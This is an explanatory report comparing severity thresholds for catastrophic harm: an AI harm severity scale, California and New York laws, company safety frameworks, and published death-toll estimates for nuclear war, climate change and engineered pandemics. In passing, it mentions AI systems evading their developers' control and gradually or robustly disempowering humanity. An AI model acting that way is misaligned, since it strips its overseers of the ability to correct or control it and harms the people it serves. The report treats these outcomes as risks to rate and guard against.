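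| Level | Product | Deaths, from | Damage, from | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | – | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 Tragic | 21 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
| 3 Severe | 21 × 34 = 714 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4 Devastating | 714 × 55 = 39,270 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| 5 Extreme | 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
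| 6 Globally catastrophic | 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 |

The next product would be about 117 billion, roughly fourteen times the number of people alive, so a seventh level would be empty.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose a sequence that grows faster and faster because the effects of AI can cascade through society, from a local incident to a threat to civilisation. This is a reason for wide bands at the top, but not for Fibonacci numbers in particular, and they say they picked the starting point to give practical limits. Multiplying by 55 each time would give limits of 55, about 3,000, about 166,000 and about 9 million deaths, then almost exactly the same final threshold. Nothing about AI makes 3.5 million deaths a more natural boundary than 9 million, so two events on either side of the 3.5 million boundary need not differ much.

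The dollar thresholds work out to $10 million per death at most levels, close to the values American regulators use when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the lives it would save. Level 4 is an exception, at $1 million per death. Wisakanto and colleagues give no reason for the difference, and the most likely explanation is a missing zero, since $400 billion would restore the usual ratio. The unemployment thresholds support this reading. At levels 1 to 3 they equal about 300 people out of work for each death, and the 12 million unemployed at level 4 fit the same ratio.

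Hurricane Katrina also suggests that level 4 should begin at $400 billion rather than $40 billion. Wisakanto and colleagues list it as an example of level 3, but its $125 billion of damage would put it at level 4 under the lower threshold. The table certainly contains one other misprint, because level 5 begins at 15,000 unemployed, which is fewer than at level 3. The usual ratio between levels would give about a billion. Anyone using the scale for economic harm should correct or at least flag both figures.

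The low ratio at level 6 probably has a different cause. At $10 million per death, 500 million deaths would correspond to $5,000 trillion, about ten times common estimates of the world's household wealth. Property losses would therefore reach their maximum well before deaths did, so a damage estimate in the hundreds of trillions is a poor guide to how many people survived.

These six levels separate large disasters that the survey rubric groups together. COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza are both at level 5, even when the influenza's toll is scaled up to today's population, at about 230 million deaths. The forecasters' threshold of 10% of humanity, about 830 million deaths, is at level 6. But 500 million deaths, the minimum for level 6, and extinction get the same rating. Extinction would kill only about 17 times as many people, but the consequences would be very different, because 500 million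 deaths would leave some 7.8 billion people who could rebuild.

Level 6 can also apply without mass death. Its other examples include a collapse of the global economy, near-total capture of economic value by AI, and most people being unable to earn enough to live. In a separate table of examples, Wisakanto and colleagues include an AI system that robustly disempowers humanity. A rater can therefore record disempowerment as a top-level harm, which a count of deaths alone would not allow. The shared level does not show whether disempowerment is less bad than 500 million deaths, equally bad or much worse.

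Assessors combine the severity level (HSL) with one of nine likelihood levels to get an overall risk level from 0 to 9. A globally catastrophic outcome with a chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million gets a risk level of 6, as does a "severe" outcome, which might kill 700 people, with a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Because outcomes of such different severity can get the same risk level, the HSL alone is the right measure of how bad an outcome could be.

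### Thresholds in laws and company policies

Legal thresholds are far lower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

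New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the Act's definition into line with California's, including its threshold of 50 people. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union has no equivalent number. Its AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that could have a significant effect on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread at scale. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign the Code set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.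 They may have to report an incident that has caused even a single death, normally within ten days of learning that their model was involved.

Company policies that give figures set them higher. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, sets its thresholds mainly by what a model could help people do. One threshold concerns chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, which is much closer to a worst case than the older wording. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) refers to additional expected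 harm "at severe scale" without fixing a number of deaths, and the word "expected" means that likelihood counts as well as severity. The companies revise these documents often, so anyone who quotes a threshold should give the date of the version.

The next table shows where the numerical thresholds would fall on the two scales, treating injuries as deaths for simplicity.

| Threshold | People | Money | Survey rubric: people, money | HSL: people, money |
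|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 3, 4 | 2, 2 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | 4, 5 | 3, 3 or 4 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | 4, 5 | 3, 3 or 4 |

A disaster that California calls catastrophic would be only "substantial" or "severe" in the Delphi study and "tragic" on the HSL scale. The thresholds also imply very different exchange rates between lives and money. California's rate is $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's is around $100 million, if thousands of people correspond to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the rate at the start of the survey rubric's top level is $100,000. These figures are not official valuations of a life, but they show that two sources can agree about how bad a disaster would be in deaths and still disagree about its level once the harm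 is converted into money.

### Why duties begin so far below the worst case

A legal threshold sets the smallest harm that justifies a duty. The threshold of 50 deaths in SB 53 is a minimum, so a risk of 5 billion deaths would also exceed it. The figure is not an estimate of how many people California expects an AI disaster to kill.

Most of the duties also apply before any harm has happened, when a developer often cannot tell how large a disaster would be. The same dangerous capability in a model could enable an attack that kills 60 people or one that kills 60,000, depending on the attacker's competence, the target and the emergency response. A low threshold lets regulators ask about that capability without first proving that the worst outcome is plausible.

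A low threshold for reporting actual incidents has the further advantage of producing evidence. Small incidents are more common than large ones, and can reveal a failed safeguard while there is still time to repair it. If companies only had to report events that killed a million people, the first report would come after the disaster that reporting was meant to help prevent. California therefore requires reports of some incidents well below its catastrophic threshold, such as an injury to one person caused by a loss of control over a model.

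The cost of the duty a threshold triggers also matters. Writing a safety framework or reporting an incident costs little compared with 50 deaths, which would amount to $500 million at the rate used in most of the HSL table. Having to stop training a model or withdraw it from sale costs far more, so a company or legislator could reasonably reserve that duty for greater harm. This may partly explain why OpenAI's threshold is higher than California's, since OpenAI uses it to decide which capabilities need safeguards before a model can be released. Companies also have a commercial interest in setting high thresholds.

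SB 53's threshold is low enough that a large warehouse fire could exceed it. This is a drawback for the study of extreme harm, because a developer could satisfy it by analysing a scenario with 100 deaths and never examine what would happen if the same failure spread across the world. The law's wording also excludes some of the most serious outcomes, because harm must arise from a single incident and take the form of death, serious injury or property damage. If AI systems gradually took over the decisions that governments and companies now make, until people could no longer reverse the change, humanity could be permanently disempowered without any such incident.

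## How severe nuclear war and climate change could be

Nuclear war and climate change are the usual comparisons for AI and engineered biology, but their estimated death tolls are less certain than they look. Published estimates for a nuclear war range from tens of millions to more than 5 billion deaths, depending mostly on how much smoke from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere. Estimates for climate change range from a few million to more than 4 billion, and the highest are based on judgement rather than modelling.

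### From explosions to famine

The heat, blast and radiation from a nuclear explosion can kill only people within their reach. Estimates of the death toll from nuclear war are larger when they include famine, which could also kill people in countries far from the fighting.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, traces the steps from explosion to famine. The explosion's heat ignites buildings and vegetation, and the blast wave starts more fires among the rubble, though it can also blow flames out. With enough fuel and the right weather, separate fires merge into a firestorm, which sends up a powerful column of hot air. With less fuel, the fire spreads along a front, as wildfires usually do.

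The smoke contains soot, or black carbon. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but there is no rain in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, so soot can stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight, which warms the sooty air and makes it rise further. The soot spreads around the world and shades the ground, which gets colder and drier. Harvests then shrink, and people starve unless they can get food elsewhere.

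### Deaths in six modelled wars

In 2022, climate and crop modellers estimated how much food would be left after each of six hypothetical nuclear wars of increasing size. They used a climate model to simulate the weather that different amounts of soot would cause, then used the results in models of four major crops and ocean fisheries. The first five wars are between India and Pakistan. The sixth is between the United States and its allies on one side and Russia on the other, with attacks on China as well. Weapon yields are in kilotons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15 kilotons.

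| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

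Famine kills between 9 and 18 times as many people as the weapons do. Even in the smallest war, average crop production falls by 7% over the first five years, a bigger drop than in any year since records began in 1961. In the largest war, production falls by about 90% after three or four years. The world's cropland cools by almost 15 °C at the worst point, whereas the whole planet was about 5 °C colder than now during the last ice age.

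For the last column, the modellers assumed that all food trade stops, stored food runs out in the first year, and people eat half of the grain that farmers would otherwise feed to animals. They also assumed that each country gives 1,911 calories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to everyone else. Rationing food this way minimizes deaths within each country, but the assumption about trade raises the death toll.

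The effect of trade is clearest in the smallest war. In the model, people have 13.5% more calories available worldwide than in 2010, because so much animal feed has become human food, but 255 million still starve because the food is in the wrong countries. Stopping trade in a normal year, with no war and no change in diet, would leave about 5% of people, or some 350 million, without enough food. In the war with 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people die without trade, though everyone could survive if countries shared all their food, wasted none and fed no crops to animals.

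In the largest war, sharing food would save far fewer people. The world would have about 77% fewer calories, leaving roughly enough to keep a third of people alive. Countries at high latitudes would lose almost all their food, and most countries could feed less than a quarter of their population. Australia would do much better because it depends heavily on wheat, which in the model grows there nearly as well as before, or better. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries, though both would probably receive many refugees.

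The model leaves out things that would reduce the toll, such as cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses, and foods like seaweed or protein grown from bacteria. It also leaves out fuel and fertiliser shortages, radioactive contamination and stronger ultraviolet light, which would increase it. The two columns of deaths shouldn't be added together, because the famine calculation still counts people the bombs killed. That calculation also uses the 2010 population of the countries in the model, 6.7 billion. The worst case, 5.3 billion deaths, is 80% of that, and 80% of today's population would be about 6.6 billion.

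### Would the soot get high enough?

All of these famine figures start with soot already in the upper atmosphere. Two groups of scientists disagree about whether it would get there. One includes Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Brian Toon of the University of Colorado, and the other works at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains that they differ over how much soot the fires would produce and what kind of fire a bomb would start in a crowded city.

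In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a war that Robock and Toon's group had already studied, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. They modelled the fireball and the fire as well as the climate. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly in the upper troposphere, they got about the same cooling as earlier researchers. The two groups therefore largely agree about what high-altitude soot would do, but disagree about how much soot the fires would send that high.

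Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos group had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, had left out the heat released when water vapour condenses in the smoke cloud, and had stopped the simulation too soon. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos scientists ran simulations with different amounts of fuel, and defended their wind speed and the simulation's short length. They conceded that the effect of condensation needed more research. They also agreed that their simulated fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that a firestorm was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

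Later work on condensation supports Robock's side. A rising plume of dry air cools by about 10 °C per kilometre, while the air around it gets only about 6 °C colder, so each extra degree of heat at the bottom lifts the plume about 250 metres further. To reach the stratosphere over the tropics, a dry plume would have to be some 60 °C hotter than its surroundings at a height of one kilometre. Physicists who simulated dry firestorms found that the plumes reached at most half that temperature difference. When they added moisture, the condensing water released enough heat to carry the plume into the stratosphere.

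Whether a firestorm would start depends heavily on how much there is to burn. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) models the same hundred weapons with different fuel loads. If 10 kilograms of fuel burn per square metre of city, the soot soon leaves the atmosphere and the global climate doesn't change. If 160 kilograms burn, and all hundred fires resemble the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reaches the stratosphere and the Earth cools for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work. Whether there is a famine can therefore depend on the fuel load, which is poorly measured.

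Past fires provide limited evidence of how much a nuclear war would cool the climate. Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima all had firestorms, and the one in Hiroshima may have released ten times as much energy as the bomb. Robock and Zambri (2018) looked for signs of cooling after American air raids burned 461 square kilometres of Japanese cities in 1945. They couldn't formally detect any, but the records of smoke, sunlight and temperature were too uncertain to rule it out. Both sides also cite forest fires. Smoke from large Canadian and Australian fires between 2017 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere and circled the world, as Robock's group had predicted smoke from a nuclear war would. The Los Alamos group thinks the record of forest fires and volcanic eruptions makes significant cooling from a small nuclear war highly unlikely.

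A worst plausible case should include the famine. Each step leading to it has been described, cities have burned in firestorms before, and the Los Alamos results don't rule it out. Those results apply to a hundred small weapons in South Asia, so they are weak evidence about thousands of larger ones used over cities in Europe, Russia and North America. They give much stronger reason to doubt the figure of 255 million deaths for the smallest war.

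The amount of soot from a full-scale war is also uncertain. Most modellers use 150 million tonnes, although an older estimate for a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact ranged from 20 to 290 million. A preprint by Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, simulated 12 to 24 million tonnes in a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for this purpose before. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and was gone within a year. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 million tonnes raised the peak amount above that height from 2 million to 5.2 million, because a thicker cloud lifts itself higher. In the smallest case, the Earth's surface warmed slightly during the first northern summer before cooling for years.

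### The National Academies' review

The National Academies' committee proposed four nuclear war scenarios for others to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. In each, the countries at war use about half of their weapons and keep the rest to deter other enemies. The largest scenario has fewer than half as many warheads as the one that produced the figure of 5.3 billion deaths. The committee also wanted modellers to include a realistic share of targets outside cities, where there is less to burn. It did no modelling itself, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit.

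The National Academies committee found that uncertainty grows at each step from the choice of targets to the final death toll. Climate models are fairly reliable, but much less is known about urban fires and how people would respond to a famine. The committee therefore concluded that nobody can yet calculate the precise social and economic outcomes of any given nuclear war. It recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

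According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the panel that launched the review wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That is reasonable advice for planners, but rating the worst plausible case still requires the extremes. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, paid for the review and helped fund the 2018 Los Alamos study. This funding is a reason to want independent teams to run the comparisons, though it doesn't make either study wrong.

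### Extinction after a nuclear war

None of the six modelled wars kills everyone. Even the largest leaves enough food for about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model. For the same amount of soot, Luke Oman put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000 at most.

The philosopher Toby Ord is inclined to think that the standard nuclear winter scenario would not be an existential catastrophe either, because people in New Zealand and parts of Australia could survive and perhaps keep their technology and institutions. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, replies that much of this technology depends on global supply chains. New Zealand could feed itself and still be unable to replace its computers or medical equipment. This is a reason to doubt a quick recovery, but not a reason to expect extinction. Permanent collapse of civilisation is therefore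 easier to defend than human extinction as the worst plausible result of nuclear war.

Some early warnings of nuclear winter were more extreme than later science supports. Baum notes that the first models, in 1983, predicted that temperatures would fall by up to 35 °C at middle latitudes. These models treated the atmosphere as a single column, and three-dimensional models have since put the cooling at around 10 °C. The astronomer Carl Sagan's famous 1983 essay based its claims about farming on a private communication with two people. Crop models came later, so older quotations about nuclear winter ending humanity should carry little weight.

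### Why the worst case for climate change is harder to state

A nuclear war could be over in a week, and most of the famine deaths would come within two years. Global warming does its damage over decades and centuries. People have time to move, plant different crops and install air conditioning, so an estimate of deaths in 2100 is partly a guess about how well they will adapt. Deciding which deaths to count is also hard. If a drought helps to start a civil war that kills 500,000 people, analysts could reasonably attribute all, some or none of those deaths to climate change.

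Models limited to well-understood causes of death give fairly low figures. The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, or about 5 million in total, from heat, malaria, diarrhoea and childhood undernutrition. In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler estimated 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if emissions stay high and warming reaches 4.1 °C. His figure includes deaths from changes in temperature but not from floods, crop failure or war.

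The slow pace of climate change also affects how severity scales rate it. If it killed 4 billion people at an even rate between 2025 and 2100, about 270 million would die in any five-year period, far short of the forecasters' threshold of 10% of humanity within five years. A rater should therefore give the total number of deaths as well as the rate. Baum adds that gradual change could be easier to adapt to, or could leave people less motivated to act until it is too late. The effects of climate change would also last for centuries, whereas the sky would clear within about a decade of a nuclear war.

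Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that uncertainty itself strengthens the case for counting climate change as a global catastrophic risk. Let S_T be the severity at which an event becomes a global catastrophe, and suppose that the severity of climate change lies somewhere between S_min and S_max. The uncertainty is then:

Z = S_max − S_min

An event is a global catastrophic risk if there is any chance that its severity exceeds the threshold S_T. If the threshold is 800 million deaths, an event that could kill 50 to 300 million people is not a global catastrophic risk, but one that could kill 20 million to 1.5 billion is. Baum concludes that climate change should count as a global catastrophic risk until research shows that it can't pass the threshold, or could do so only in trivially rare cases.

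The argument is a good answer to anyone who treats a lack of evidence as reassurance. Its weakness is that a hazard can qualify because nobody has studied it, and Baum acknowledges that a range can widen entirely at the lower end. The argument also doesn't establish how high S_max is, which would require describing how the deaths would happen.

In 2021, Beard and colleagues wrote that climate change had no clear and credible mechanism for causing a global catastrophe, and contrasted it with nuclear winter. Baum thinks the contrast is mistaken. At 20 °C of warming, much of the world would at times be too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. That is as clear a mechanism as nuclear winter, and people could survive either with enough preparation. But 20 °C is far beyond what climate scientists project for this century, even with very high emissions. Baum accepts that more moderate warming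 may cause a global catastrophe only through a complicated chain of events involving food, disease and conflict. The same may be true of a small nuclear war.

Writers who have considered different levels of warming mostly think civilisation would collapse at much less warming than it would take to cause extinction. Baum quotes the science writer Mark Lynas, who thinks food shortages are the most likely trigger for a large-scale collapse at 3 °C, calls a global collapse probable at 4 °C, and considers extinction unlikely even at 5 °C. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman call anything above 6 °C an indisputable global catastrophe. Ord finds it hard to see how heat stress could threaten humanity's whole future, since some coasts and highlands would stay habitable even at 20 °C. These are all judgements. Baum also objects that Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is too strict,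 because it excludes any catastrophe that leaves some chance of recovery.

### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

*Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues, is the best-known call to study the worst case of climate change. They define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity and severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and argue that scientists have neglected the possibility. They don't estimate how many people would die, but propose a research programme on how climate change could cause mass death through famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease, and on how one failure could set off others.

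About 30 million people now live in places where the average annual temperature is above 29 °C. Kemp and colleagues estimate that, with high emissions and rapid population growth, the number would reach about 2 billion by 2070, including people in countries with nuclear weapons. If heat and water shortages helped to start a war between India and Pakistan, many of the deaths would be counted in both the nuclear and the climate estimates. A rater comparing the two threats has to decide which one to count them under. Removing them from the climate total would also remove one of the most likely ways for that total to reach a billion.

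Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers already use very high emissions scenarios too often, and that these scenarios have become implausible as countries move away from coal. In their view, more work on extreme warming would further distort the picture. Kemp and colleagues answered that the climate could be more sensitive than expected, and that even moderate warming might set off a chain of disasters. Baum also cites evidence that high warming receives less research attention than its probability justifies.

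Both sides have a point. The critics are right that a worst case shouldn't assume unlimited growth in coal use. But warming of 4 °C or more is still possible with lower emissions, though less likely, because natural feedbacks could add to the warming. Neither side's argument includes an estimate of deaths.

### The actuaries' scale

*Planetary Solvency* (2025) does give death tolls. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for British actuaries, wrote it with climate scientists at the University of Exeter. Actuaries check whether insurers could pay their claims in a very bad year, so they are used to considering the worst outcomes first. The report argues that economists' models often leave out tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or a major ocean current, and therefore underestimate the cost of severe warming.

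The three highest of the scale's severity bands are:

| Band | Deaths | Loss of world economic output |
|---|---|---|
| Decimation | Over 800 million | At least 10% |
| Catastrophic | Over 2 billion | At least 25% |
| Extreme | Over 4 billion | At least 50% |

The actuaries associate warming of more than 2 °C by 2050 with the catastrophic band, and warming of 3 °C or more by then with the extreme band. Newspapers reported the link between 3 °C and the extreme band as a warning that climate change could kill 4 billion people.

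The thresholds for deaths are 10%, 25% and 50% of a world population of 8 billion, and the thresholds for lost output are the same percentages. These round figures are convenient for a scale, but they don't come from a model of mortality and aren't evidence that a particular level of warming would kill that many people. The pairing of deaths with output is also doubtful, because American output fell by more than a quarter in the Great Depression and nowhere near a quarter of Americans died.

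The link between 2 °C and 2 billion deaths is the hardest part to accept. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects warming of about 2 °C around the middle of the century even in an intermediate-emissions scenario. Two billion deaths by 2050 would mean about 80 million extra deaths a year, more than the roughly 60 million people who now die each year from all causes. Bressler's total is less than a twentieth as large, even though it covers twice the warming and a much longer period. His model leaves out the worst dangers, but famine, war and the collapse of states would have to account for almost all of the gap, and the actuaries don't calculate deaths from any of these.

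The bands are more useful for rating disasters than for forecasting them. They separate disasters that the survey rubric and the Harm Severity Levels both give their top rating. The largest modelled nuclear war is in the extreme band, and the war with 47 million tonnes of soot is in the catastrophic band. A war that killed 360 million people directly, without a famine, would fall short of decimation. However, the highest band has no upper limit, so 4.1 billion deaths and extinction get the same rating.

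### Low, central and high figures

Comparing threats, as RAND did for six hazards in 2024, means comparing these very different kinds of estimate. The table below shows whether each figure is modelled, extrapolated from a model's results, or based on judgement.

The low and central figures for nuclear war assume that 2,000 warheads are used, as in the National Academies' largest scenario, and that two-thirds of them hit cities. Scaling down from the 4,400-weapon war gives about 110 million direct deaths and 45 million tonnes of soot. The low figure assumes that too little soot rises high enough to cause a famine. The central figure uses the death toll from the war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, the closest case that anyone has modelled. The high figure is the death toll from the famine after the 4,400-weapon war.

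For climate change, the low figure is the World Health Organization's estimate for 2030 to 2050. The central figure is Bressler's total to 2100, which he got by extending known effects of temperature to a hotter world. The high figure is the bottom of the actuaries' extreme band. It is much less well supported than the high figure for nuclear war, which at least comes from a calculation that other scientists can check and rerun.

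| Threat | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war between the United States and Russia | 110 million (extrapolated) | 2.5 billion (extrapolated) | 5.3 billion (modelled) |
| Climate change | 5 million (modelled) | 83 million (extrapolated) | Over 4 billion (judged) |

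## Estimating the worst case for engineered biology

Nobody is known to have started a pandemic on purpose, so estimates of how bad an engineered pandemic (one whose pathogen was deliberately modified or designed) could be rest on weaker evidence than estimates for nuclear war. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) draws on a risk assessment, written by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for the American government, that lists 42 bioterrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one of them, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone, and it killed five people. The deadliest wartime attack in the paper's data, by Japan in China, started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. A worst case of 3 billion deaths would be 100,000 times as large.

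### The arithmetic of a pandemic

The number of people who die directly from a pandemic is the product of three numbers:

deaths = population × share infected × share of the infected who die

The 1918 influenza infected about a third of humanity. If it killed 50 million people out of 1.8 billion, about 8.3% of the infected died. Textbooks often give a fatality rate of 2.5%, but that would mean only 15 million deaths, slightly below the lowest estimate of the toll. With today's population, the same shares give:

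8.3 billion × 1/3 × 8.3% ≈ 230 million deaths

For a much worse case, suppose that 80% of people catch a disease that kills half of them:

8.3 billion × 80% × 50% ≈ 3.3 billion deaths

This toll is about 14 times higher because the share infected is 2.4 times higher and the fatality rate is 6 times higher. The table also includes a milder case and a more extreme one.

| Case | Share infected | Share of infected who die | Deaths | Share of humanity |
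|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza, fatality rate cut by 90% | 33% | 0.83% | 23 million | 0.3% |
| 1918 influenza | 33% | 8.3% | 230 million | 2.8% |
| Much worse | 80% | 50% | 3.3 billion | 40% |
| Near the limit | 95% | 95% | 7.5 billion | 90% |

A pandemic that kills billions would differ from that of 1918 mainly in its lethality, which can increase more than the number of people infected. A disease that already infects a third of humanity can infect at most three times as many people, but one that kills 8.3% of its victims could become twelve times as deadly. Medical treatment also mainly affects lethality. In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (80,000 Hours, 2020), the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis cites a model of the 1918 virus striking the modern world. The model estimates tens of millions of deaths, about as many as in 1918 despite the much larger population,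 because the death rate among people who fall ill would be 90% lower.

The share of people infected matters more when the death toll is close to extinction. If a disease killed everyone who caught it but 5% of people never did, 415 million would survive. A pandemic that killed 99% of humanity would leave 83 million people, far more than lived at any time in prehistory. One that killed 99.99%, a case RAND has considered, would leave about 830,000. To kill everyone by itself, a disease would have to infect everyone and kill everyone it infected.

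The share infected depends on how many other people each patient infects. Epidemiologists call the average, in a population without immunity, the reproduction number, or R. In the simplest model, everybody mixes at random and nobody changes their behaviour. The share of people who eventually catch the disease, a, then satisfies this equation:

a = 1 − e^(−R × a)

If R is 1.2, about 31% of people catch the disease. If R is 2, 80% do, and if R is 3, 94% do. Above 3, a higher R adds few infections.

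The equation can also be used to estimate the effect of a public response. A disease with an R of 2.4 would infect 88% of people. If school closures, masks and isolation of the sick halved R to 1.2, only 31% would catch it. At a fatality rate of 50%, deaths would fall from about 3.7 billion to 1.3 billion. If the response brought R below 1, the outbreak would die out. Two analysts who agree on a pathogen's biology can therefore produce estimates that differ by billions of deaths, because they expect different responses from governments and the public.

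None of this counts people who die without catching the disease. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how different regions would fare in a global catastrophe, estimates that a biological catastrophe would directly kill tens to hundreds of millions of people or more. It warns that the collapse of healthcare, supply chains and farming could push the total far higher. Crops would still grow, because a pandemic would not darken the sky as a nuclear war might, but people in cities could starve if enough farm workers and lorry drivers were dead, ill or afraid to leave home.

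### Published estimates

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security helped to establish "global catastrophic biological risks" as a subject. Its researchers' definition, quoted in *For the Good of the Globe*, covers sudden, extraordinary and widespread disasters that governments and the private sector together cannot control. The definition sets no minimum death toll. Because it depends on whether a disaster can be controlled, a pathogen could qualify in one decade but not the next if someone developed a good vaccine in between.

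The centre did estimate the deaths from one scenario in 2018, in an exercise called Clade X. Current and former American officials played government leaders facing an engineered virus that was moderately contagious and moderately lethal. In the scenario, 150 million people died within 20 months, and the organisers projected up to 900 million deaths if no vaccine arrived. The virus was fictional, so these figures depend on the designers' assumptions. They still show that, if the response failed, a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity without having extreme properties.

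Millett and Snyder-Beattie instead wanted to know whether spending money to prevent human extinction by disease is worthwhile, so they estimated its probability in three ways. Each method also includes a judgement about severity, namely the chance that a disaster of a certain size becomes an existential catastrophe.

One method uses an informal survey of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford. Their median estimates were a 10% chance that a single engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. Together, these figures suggest that about one in five engineered pandemics that killed a billion people would end humanity. For natural pandemics, the medians were 5% and 0.05%, a ratio of one in a hundred. These ratios are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie call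 the answers subjective and unreliable. But the participants evidently thought that an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would be far more likely to cause extinction than a natural one of that size.

The second method starts from accidents in research on potentially pandemic pathogens. Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that such research in the United States would accidentally cause a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply it by four because they assume that a quarter of the research is American. They also assume that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would be existential, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". Gryphon estimated that a pandemic caused by an ordinary influenza strain escaping from a laboratory would kill 4 million to 80 million people. Other scientists have suggested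 that some modified strains could kill up to a billion.

The third method extrapolates from past terrorism and war. Deaths in both have a heavy tail, which means that a few very large events account for much of the total harm. Earlier researchers fitted a curve called a power law to chemical and biological attacks, and on this curve, the chance that an attack kills more than x people is:

P = x^(−0.5)

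The probability that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then 0.000014. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that a disaster of this size would lead to extinction. For war, they use a slightly different exponent and assume that a new war starts every two years and that biological weapons are responsible for a tenth of the most extreme death tolls.

| Method | Starting disaster | Chance that it becomes existential | Resulting risk per century |
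|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | Engineered pandemic with over 1 billion deaths | About 1 in 5 (implied) | 2% by 2100 |
| Laboratory research | Any global pandemic from such research | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law, terrorism | Attack with over 5 billion deaths | 1 in 10 | 0.014% |
| Power law, war | Biological war with over 5 billion deaths | 1 in 10 | 0.005% |

The last column gives likelihoods, which differ by a factor of more than 10,000. The third column is more useful for rating severity, although its figures are assumptions or survey answers. It shows that even people who worry a great deal about extinction expect most pandemics that kill billions to leave survivors who eventually recover.

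Lewis thinks the power-law method extrapolates extremely far from its data. Almost all the attacks used to fit the curve killed very few people, and other factors might affect the distribution among the deadliest attacks. The formula also has no upper limit on deaths, so it gives a positive probability to an attack that kills 50 billion people, about six times the world's population.

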